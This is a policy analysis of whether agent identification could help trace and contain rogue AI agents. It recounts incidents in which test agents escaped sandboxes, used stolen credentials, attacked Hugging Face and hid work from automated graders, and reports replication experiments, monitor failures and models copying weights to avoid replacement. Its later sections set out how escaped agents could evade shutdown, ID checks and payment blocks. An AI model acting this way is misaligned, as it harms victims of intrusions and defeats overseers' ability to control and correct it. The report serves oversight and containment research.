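OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour for weeks. In May, agents in training found they could leave notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

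Also on 26 May, other agents used six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on its site, and one agent set up a relay there for web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. But the service that OpenAI ran to control its models' web access had logged what these agents did, so OpenAI had records of its agents acting on Hugging Face under other people's names more than six weeks before the intrusion. Attribution was one purpose of the controls on agents' network access.

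On 27 June, OpenAI's security software flagged suspicious traffic inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it, but the leaders of incident response didn't grasp why the message board mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

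The June alert is probably the most important part of this case for assessing agent IDs. Two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI knew which test was causing trouble, whose test it was and roughly what the agents were doing, and it could have stopped them. An ID might have added a list of the individual agents, but the responders' mistake was to think the behaviour was tolerable.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim could easily be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it already knowing what had happened. Even if OpenAI is right, the alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call in June.

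### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

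The agents had made up names for themselves. The one that started the board named itself after its exercise. When another agent with the same exercise turned up ten hours later, it chose a variation on the name so that the others could tell them apart. Agents used these names to direct questions to each other, assign work and settle who was in charge of what, so the names worked as an informal ID system.

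Wijk and colleagues could also trace messages to individual agents. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The tracing didn't require a registry, but it did require the developer's own records, and Hugging Face could not have done it from its side. The whole investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI.

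Identifying the agent that performed an action doesn't necessarily identify the one that organised it. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. An ID on the agents that ran commands at Hugging Face would not have revealed this coordinator. This makes no difference to Hugging Face, because every agent leads to OpenAI, but responders inside OpenAI might have wanted to stop the coordinators first. The attack faded after the main coordinators' runs had ended, but many other runs had also ended by then and the agents were finding little of use, so it's hard to say how much the coordinators mattered.

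The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught them making errors and could not rule out that they had lied. Some of the agents' own records were also unreliable. Wijk and colleagues also say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

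The investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, or the events in May and on 19 July. Most of the published account of how the two companies made the link, and why OpenAI missed the earlier signals, therefore comes from OpenAI.

The successful trace is less reassuring because the agents seem not to have been hiding from human investigators. They did try to disguise what they had done, but Wijk and colleagues found that, in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated program they thought would grade their work, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents reused one storage account for days and left an OpenAI hostname in the victim's records. An agent trying to avoid investigators would probably have been more careful.

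### Would IDs have shortened the delay?

If Hugging Face had asked every agent for an ID, these agents would almost certainly not have shown one. They used other people's credentials, so their requests looked like they came from ordinary users, and they sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. An ID tied to each account would have pointed to the users who had leaked their credentials. Rejecting every program without an ID would presumably have shut out many honest customers who use ordinary software.

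Measures at OpenAI's end look more promising. One is to give every instance inside a laboratory its own credential. Many of OpenAI's research agents had shared a single credential for the internal server. With separate credentials, the responders in June and early July could have seen which agents were misusing the server and cut off only those. Not intervening might then have seemed less attractive, because stopping those agents wouldn't have meant stopping the whole test.

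Labels showing which exercise each agent was working on could also have helped. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Responders with such labels would have known to check the agents working on those 198 first.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests when it rebuilt the server, but by 9 July agents were getting anonymous access to the server. Removing a shared credential doesn't improve attribution unless each agent gets its own. Even then, agents could have shared their credentials, as they did with Hugging Face's, or created new ones. On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An internal ID is only trustworthy if something outside the agents' reach assigns and checks it, which is hard to guarantee when the agents are good at breaking into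 systems.

OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, which will require it to label what is running. The clean-up showed why this is useful. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on any model in the research model's family. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version. Although OpenAI owned all the machines involved, it took ten days from the alert to find every version.

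A second measure, and probably the cheapest, is a contact point at each large AI company for reports of suspicious agents. On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch and together had most of the evidence they needed. Neither had a reason to compare evidence, because OpenAI was calling as a possible victim. Hugging Face's public announcement gave no hostnames or account names for other companies to check. If Hugging Face had sent these privately to the main AI companies on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server within a day.

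That would have saved three or four days. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion was over, but it might have prevented what happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents used material left behind by the earlier ones to get deep into the company's cloud systems. A warning two days before would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop the tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists disclosure standards among the open questions. A victim may not want to send its evidence to a company that could be the culprit, and a company worried about its reputation may not answer honestly. OpenAI did answer, and published the next day.

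Under the third measure, a laboratory's network would attach a signed label to everything its agents send out. The OpenAI hostname was in effect an accidental label. A deliberate one that Hugging Face could read automatically might have led it to phone OpenAI on 11 July, within hours of the first break-in. Only this measure of the three could have let Hugging Face reach OpenAI while the intrusion was still going on.

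But a label might easily have failed in July. OpenAI thought these agents had no way out, so it would have had to label traffic it didn't believe existed. The agents had also taken control of parts of the route and passed some requests through outside services, which could have removed the label. A label would have been more likely to work in May, when agents went online through OpenAI's own web service. Hugging Face could then have noticed that an OpenAI agent was using a private customer's credential, and asked why. The search of providers' logs that Chocron and colleagues propose wouldn't have needed a label, but it would have found these agents only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

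Identification might also have helped the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a self-hosted model and finished the analysis in hours, but a smaller company without the hardware or expertise could have been unable to do so. If providers could verify that an agent belonged to a known security team, they could let it analyse attack evidence even if they blocked anonymous customers' agents from doing so.

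### Anthropic traced its incidents in the opposite direction

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

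Hugging Face noticed an intruder but didn't know whose agent it was. In the Anthropic case, the developer found the intrusions in its own logs and then looked for the victims. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach at first had noticed nothing. Even if their records had contained an agent ID, they would not have read it, so a tracing method that starts with a complaint would not have worked.

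Anthropic's search also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had left out, and these revealed a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had the full transcript all along. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the search found no other cases as serious as these four.

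Better monitoring wouldn't necessarily have caught all of these incidents. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true. Investigators can use a log to identify which agent did something much more reliably than to determine whether the agent knew it was doing harm.

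The same incident shows how an agent can get an account in nobody's name. Claude tried to publish a malicious software package on a public registry of Python software, which required an account with an email address. The first email providers it tried required a phone number, which it couldn't get, but it eventually found one that didn't. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The phone check was only as effective as the most lenient email provider the registry accepted, and careless signers create the same problem for phone calls.

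It may not always be obvious whom an ID should name. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a case that Britain's AISI reported on 4 August, in which Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic made the model, but AISI was operating it and was the one able to stop the test, so if an ID had named only the developer, a complaint would have gone to the wrong place first.

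Later reports describe less dramatic behaviour. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to governments (Moon 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A label on the laboratory's traffic could be quite useful for minor nuisances like an unwanted form, because the website's owner would know whom to contact without calling in forensic specialists.

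### A reason for IDs, or for better containment?

Hadfield and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case as a reason to build ID systems, because they worry that nobody will trace the next rogue agents. The details support this worry, since the trace depended on an alert from another test, a hostname the agents hadn't hidden and a developer willing to admit responsibility. The case offers less support for ID systems, because IDs that agents present to the services they use would not have helped. The measures that might have helped are ones a laboratory applies to its own machines and network.

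Others, including the security company Recorded Future in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, see the incident mainly as a failure by OpenAI to control its own tests. OpenAI's account fits this reading well. Commands and small programs reached Hugging Face's servers, but the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could switch them off. It began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July, and on 25 July it halted all use and training of the research model. If OpenAI had stopped the run in June or properly blocked the tests' internet access, there would have been no intrusion to trace.

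The second reading is better for this incident. But a developer can only switch off agents that it knows are misbehaving, and OpenAI went nine days without knowing that the intruder in the news was its own agent. While a rogue agent is still on its developer's machines, identification therefore has a modest role in getting a victim's complaint quickly to the people who can switch the agent off. In a two-day intrusion, the complaint has to reach them within hours, and they have to take it more seriously than OpenAI's staff took the alert in June. If the agent has copied its model to someone else's machines, the developer can no longer switch it off.

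## Could IDs help find an agent that has copied itself to machines its developer does not control?

An agent that has copied itself onto other machines can run without an ID, so an ID is unlikely to lead investigators straight to it. Records from before its escape could still show where it came from, and a list of legitimate agents could limit the damage if a government has to shut machines down. How much either would help depends partly on how well agents can copy themselves, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

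### What an agent needs to copy itself

To replicate outside its developer's control, an agent needs a copy of its model, machines to run it on, and copies that last long enough to make more.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A closed model's weights are stored on its developer's or provider's servers, so an agent running on a closed model would have to steal them to copy itself. An agent running on an open-weight model can download the weights, which are public. Either way, the agent needs machines with enough AI chips and memory, and most computers can't run the larger models.

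Whether the copies survive depends on how quickly people shut them down. If each copy makes *b* working copies a day on average and lasts *T* days, the number of successors it leaves is

*b* × *T*.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If a copy lasts ten days and makes a new copy every five days, it produces two copies and the population grows. If responders cut its life to four days, it produces 0.8 copies on average and the population shrinks. Responders can therefore stop the spread without finding every copy at once, provided they find them quickly. This calculation leaves out dormant copies, which may outlast the search, and it overstates growth once suitable machines run out.

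### How well agents can do it

Air and colleagues told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Their table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6% |
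| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the test doesn't show that they could escape from their developers. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs, but this offers little protection, because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away.

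In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single prompt at the start and ended the test after the third copy.

These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a single flaw and no further defences, the researchers told the agents which server to attack, and every server had the necessary chips. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck on the open internet to be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

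In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of replication. They told agents to keep a service running on a cluster of machines while an automatic process kept scaling it down. An agent succeeded if it set up a separate copy of the service that the process didn't affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 70%, while 14 of the 21 model variants never succeeded. None of the models was newer than May 2025, and the copies stayed inside a cluster that the agent already had permission to use.

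In both experiments, people gave the agents a task that required or encouraged copying, so the results don't show whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, Britain's AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights after learning that a new model would replace them.

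*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it reviews conflict. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. It now looks too cautious about whether models can copy themselves onto weakly protected machines, but still seems fair about whether they would do so unprompted and survive on the open internet. Nobody can responsibly test that by releasing a self-copying agent, so the evidence may remain weak until an agent escapes.

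METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is a good reason for both companies to reconsider.

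### What an ID can no longer do

An ID normally names the person or organisation an agent acts for, but nobody directs an escaped agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of copies that an organisation believes it has shut down. Their actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, so a victim might be able to sue it, but it may be unable to switch the copies off.

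The agent can also drop its ID, or run where nobody asks for one. Revoking the ID may not work either. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check the ID, no one can reliably tell them all that it has been revoked. Current decentralised systems therefore make IDs expire quickly. An escaped agent would then soon lose access to services that require a valid ID, but investigators would also lose a label that might have helped them track it.

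The same report, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, places rogue replication "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". An organisation can limit an agent's spending, its computing power and the number of copies it makes, or choose a less capable model, but only while it still controls the agent.

IDs would work better on agents that copy themselves without trying to hide. In one of Liu and colleagues' successful runs, the agent named its new copy after the old one and added the word "backup". If the cluster automatically gave every copy an ID linked to its parent, the operator could easily find and delete surplus copies. Some agents, including one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, made far too many copies, so the IDs would be useful even if no agent ever escaped.

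### Tracing a copy back to where it started

When responders seize a server running an unknown agent, they can ask AI developers to compare its weights with those of their own models. If the weights match a closed model, they probably leaked or escaped from its developer or from a company the developer had trusted with them. If they match an open-weight model, anyone who downloaded it could have started the agent.

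The model found on a seized server may not be the one that escaped, so identifying it could also lead investigators to the wrong company. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude copied Qwen's weights to a new server, where an investigator would have found Alibaba's model and no sign of Anthropic's weights. A real agent might switch to a smaller model that needs less hardware, or train one to imitate itself.

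Files copied along with the weights could reveal more. In the test across three continents, the agent copied its software and original prompt as well as its weights, and each new copy received the same prompt. In a real case, such files might contain an account name, the first operator's instructions or the ID the agent used before it escaped. An agent trying to hide could remove these details, but one that copied its whole working directory might not.

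An old ID would be most useful for finding the right logs. Investigators could use it to identify the company that had run the agent, and that company's records might show when the agent left, which machines it contacted and which passwords it had stolen. Investigators could then search those machines for other copies. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the hostname of an OpenAI server served a similar purpose. A company's logs would cover only the first escape, though, so investigators would have to trace later copies through the records on each machine they had used. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, they could be gone before anyone asks for them.

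All of this assumes that someone has already found a copy. Air and colleagues list several signs of replication, including large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips and network scanning. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models between machines and run them on new servers. A new copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so even if a security team noticed one within a day, many more could already exist.

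Outsiders would find it even harder to detect such an agent. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems outside human control. They rate the feasibility of spotting replication across infrastructure as low, rising to high if regulators have access to non-public data. They consider traffic to companies that run advanced models for customers the most reliable signal, but a complete copy runs its own model and so wouldn't produce that traffic.

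Investigators could also try to recognise agents by habits such as their preferred cloud provider or quirks in their language. Bollinger and colleagues rate this as more feasible than spotting replication directly, but less valuable. Recognising these habits could help link sightings of the same agent even if it has no ID. The methods are largely untested because, as of June 2026, there had been no confirmed loss-of-control incident to try them on.

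### Finding the machines

Emergency plans rely mostly on controlling the hardware an agent needs, whether or not anyone can identify the agent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt. In an emergency, one task would be to find the machines running a rogue AI, for example through their IP addresses. This might be easy if the AI had spread to only a few data centres, but it could be "effectively impossible" if the AI had spread to home computers or a network of hijacked devices.

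Barnett and colleagues grade how ready most of the tools are. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The last column lists what IDs might add.

| Tool | Readiness in 2025 | What IDs might add |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres | High | A record of who should be using the chips |
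| Chips that report their own location | Low | The same |
| Monitoring or restricting computing in data centres | High | A way to tell expected agents from unexpected ones |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Very little, since few owners would register what they run |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium | A record of which agents had access to the weights |
| Shutting machines down | Not graded; fairly simple in data centres, possibly infeasible elsewhere | A list of agents to leave running |

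The hardware tools have a big advantage over IDs because an agent can drop its ID but can't run without chips. However, knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal which ones a rogue agent is using, and the tools for home computers barely exist. Protecting weights would help prevent a closed model from escaping, but wouldn't help with models that anyone can download.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest that watermarks in AI-generated text might help locate a rogue AI. This would work only if the copies still produced the watermark. If the watermark came from the provider's software instead of the model itself, a copy running on different software might not produce it.

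### Deciding which machines to leave on

If responders can't tell which machines are running the agent, they may have to shut down many that aren't. Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for this possibility in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The paper leaves out detection and verification, on the grounds that the response should still work even if those work poorly. Gruetzemacher doesn't assume that responders can identify the AI systems involved or the infrastructure those systems depend on, and so accepts that "indiscriminate infrastructure disruption" may be necessary.

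Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of containment. The mildest isolates particular systems, up to a single data centre. The next shuts down groups of machines or whole cloud regions and disrupts networks. The most severe cuts off critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall between the first two levels, because an agent that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread much further.

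IDs could be most valuable here, because a good register might let a government use a milder level of response. Suppose a cloud region has 10,000 servers and some of them are running copies of a rogue agent. Without knowing which ones, the government might have to shut down the whole region, including servers that hospitals use. If a register listed the agents each server was supposed to run, responders could check the servers against it, leave the matching ones on, and isolate the rest.

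The register would have to list what should be running on a server as well as who owns it. Every successful copy in Air and colleagues' tests ended up on a server the agent had broken into, and in real life such a server would have a legitimate owner. Responders would also need to check the server from outside, because an agent with full control of it could report whatever they expected to see.

A rogue agent might carry a legitimate agent's ID, especially if it had copied that agent's files. Tying each ID to one machine would help, because an ID that appeared on two machines would then be a warning sign. Fake registrations are another danger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. If a rogue agent could register its copies just as easily,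 the list of agents to spare would protect it.

Speed matters most just after an agent escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable escaped agent still depends on a few machines that responders can identify. An ID that quickly led responders to the developer's logs could help them act within that period. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to connect their evidence. In nine days, one escaped agent would become 512 if it and all its copies each made one new copy a day.

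An agent could survive even a successful shutdown by splitting its weights across many home devices and leaving a program there that restarts it when news reports suggest that restrictions are ending. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat before they switch everything back on, and to bring systems back in a restricted "safe mode" first. A register could help responders identify which agents to bring back and whom to contact about them. It couldn't rule out dormant copies, because they would have no reason to register.

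A dormant copy that became active would need more computing power to spread again. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms. They list these checks as a way to slow a rogue AI's spread, separately from the methods for finding it.

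## Could ID checks deny a rogue agent money, computing power and dangerous materials?

The strongest argument that IDs could help prevent catastrophe applies even if a rogue agent never shows one. If banks, cloud companies and DNA suppliers refuse to deal with unidentified agents, a rogue agent could run short of what it needs even if nobody traces it. Chan and colleagues make the general point in their infrastructure paper that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do.

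### The proposal

Hadfield and colleagues model their stricter requirements for bank accounts, AI chips and biological materials on the way people use ID, which they need to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They focus most on money, probably because it can buy the chips and materials. They worry that agents could build up wealth faster than regulators can react, either on a malicious person's instructions or, in future, of their own accord. The new payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how agents pay and do nothing about this. Hadfield and colleagues therefore suggest compliance checks before an agent can make payments, limits on the kinds of payment it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents.

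A freeze would work best against an agent that saves its money. If an agent has built up $1 million in one account, freezing the account cuts it off from the whole sum. If it spends its earnings on computing every day, it loses access to only a day's income and needs a new account. Unlike refusing to open an account, freezing one also requires the bank to learn that it belongs to a rogue agent, so someone has to trace the agent at least as far as the account.

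### What sellers check now

The table shows the position in the United States in December 2026. None of these checks asks whether the customer is an AI agent.

| Resource | Legal duty to check | What the seller looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Yes, for all customers | The account holder's identity, and a company's owners |
| Rented AI chips | No general duty; export rules cover some very large customers | Where the customer and its parent company are based |
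| Synthetic DNA | For buyers with federal research money, fully in force from October 2027; otherwise voluntary | The customer's identity and the genetic sequence |

Chan and colleagues note that if an agent uses its owner's bank account, its actions are by default attributable to the owner. A rogue agent with no owner would need a person's or company's documents to open an account, an obstacle that exists even without agent IDs.

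Computing power has the weakest checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but not their American ones. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* describes the rule as a way to prevent malicious use of AI models. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the department as processing the responses.

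The department did issue a binding rule on remote access to AI chips in November 2026, but it targets companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop those companies from renting chips in overseas data centres that they can't buy, and it requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each copy of a rogue agent needed eight such chips, about 95 copies could run below the threshold. Even above it, the rule would apply only if they rented in the name of a company from one of those countries.

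The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was about to renew his call for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would instead let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Both proposals are mainly about China, but a law that made cloud companies verify all their AI customers would also hinder a rogue agent.

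### DNA suppliers check the order as well as the customer

A company that makes synthetic DNA can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The US government has published guidance on this since 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the guidance was voluntary until a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of research funding, and that another executive order reversed this in 2025.

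On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement policy, which requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of a genetic sequence) with a system that the standards agency NIST has tested, and report suspicious orders to the authorities. They must also keep records of their dealings with customers for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

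Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The Senate bill S. 3741 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. An open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) supports mandatory screening, and its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. An American law wouldn't bind every foreign supplier, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may screen anyway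 to keep access to the American market.

Unlike identity checks, sequence screening works even if the customer gives a false identity. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence for an unapproved buyer doesn't need to know whether a scientist, a terrorist or an agent placed the order. Suppliers still need to check customers, because some laboratories have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, and a rogue agent could pretend to be one of them.

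### How much of an agent's income would a block have to stop?

Suppose each copy of a rogue agent earns $60 a day from online work and pays $24 a day for computing. If checks on payments block a share *f* of its earnings, the copies can pay for growth only while

60 × (1 − *f*) > 24.

Growth stops at *f* = 0.6, and blocking less than that still slows it. In the table, a new copy also costs $180 to set up, each copy saves until it can afford another, and nobody shuts any copies down. All these figures are assumptions.

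| Share of earnings blocked | Left each day after paying for computing | Days to save for a new copy | Copies after 60 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $36 | 5 | 4,096 |
| 0.3 | $18 | 10 | 64 |
| 0.5 | $6 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.6 | $0 | Never | 1 |
| 0.7 | −$6 | Never | 0, once any savings run out |

This result is encouraging for supporters of ID checks. A block that misses half the money still reduces the number of copies after two months from thousands to four, which gives responders far more time to find them.

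But 60% is a demanding target, and the poor record of bank checks against determined criminals gives little reason for confidence. The target also moves. If a copy earns *r* a day and its computing costs *c*, growth stops only when the blocked share reaches

1 − *c*/*r*.

If the copies become good enough to earn $120 a day, the share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If they still earn $60 but their computing cost falls to $6, it rises to 0.9. More capable agents and cheaper computing both make the block harder to achieve, so a check that works against one generation of agents may fail against the next.

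A partial block helps much less with biological materials than with earnings. Monrad and colleagues' *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets 2030 goals for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 72% of suppliers would catch it. Blocking 72% of earnings would stop the copies in the example from multiplying, but catching 72% of dangerous orders could still fail, because the buyer might need only one delivery. Reporting refused orders helps make up for this, since it can alert the authorities before the buyer tries elsewhere. Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard for bad actors to work out which suppliers might let an order through.

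### Stolen computers and cryptocurrency

An agent that steals its computing power pays nothing for it, so *c* falls to zero and the copies can keep multiplying unless the block catches all their income. Even a complete block might not stop them, because copies on hacked servers, like those in Air and colleagues' tests, may not need money. If the copies steal only half their computing power, the average cost falls to $12 a day, and the block has to catch 80% of their earnings instead of 60%.

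If a rogue agent runs a copy of itself on a stolen server, the server's owner may notice and shut it down, while a paying customer can keep a machine for as long as the bills are paid. ID checks on rentals could therefore still help by pushing rogue agents towards stolen machines, which they are more likely to lose. But this depends on the owners' security teams, and it does nothing about an agent that can cause a catastrophe within a few days of breaking in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to rent any chips, because OpenAI was already running them.

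Cryptocurrency also weakens the block, because it gives agents an income that doesn't pass through banks. In the example, a copy needs $24 a day for computing, which is 40% of what it earns. If it takes more than 40% of its earnings in cryptocurrency, it can keep growing even if banks block every ordinary payment. Hadfield and colleagues think cryptocurrency would be a particularly dangerous alternative because almost anyone can use it, it has no built-in identity check, and nobody can reverse a payment. They also warn that strict rules on ordinary payments could drive agents towards it. Agents may also be able to earn it from each other. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no authentication system for dealings between agents comparable to the ones banks use for people.

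The agent still has to spend the money, however, and a cloud company that verifies its customers can refuse the agent whatever currency it offers. Checks on computing would therefore cover some of the gaps in checks on money. A rogue agent that rents its machines would have to get past both, or find a provider that accepts cryptocurrency without verifying its customers.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to. This would cost companies little, and it might restrain an agent that had gone wrong in some other way but still refused. It wouldn't stop a malicious person, who could give the instruction or retrain a downloaded model. Companies also couldn't rely on it once an agent was ignoring its developer's intentions.

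### Posing as a person, or hiring one

An agent can try to avoid a rule that applies only to agents by claiming to be human. Many services never meet their customers, and Chan and colleagues note that some online services know a user only by a pseudonym. An agent may also be able to look for the weakest check, as Claude did when it needed an email account in one of Anthropic's tests.

An agent with a stolen identity can pass a stricter check, at least until the identity's owner notices. If the agent steals the password to an existing cloud account, it may not face a check at all, because the company has already verified the real customer. Checking identity again whenever a customer suddenly rents many more chips would catch some of these thefts.

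Hiring someone to open an account may be the hardest method to stop. The person has genuine documents, opens the account honestly or with a plausible story, and hands over the password. They may believe they are working for an ordinary company. The bank or cloud company has correctly verified a human customer, but the agent controls the account.

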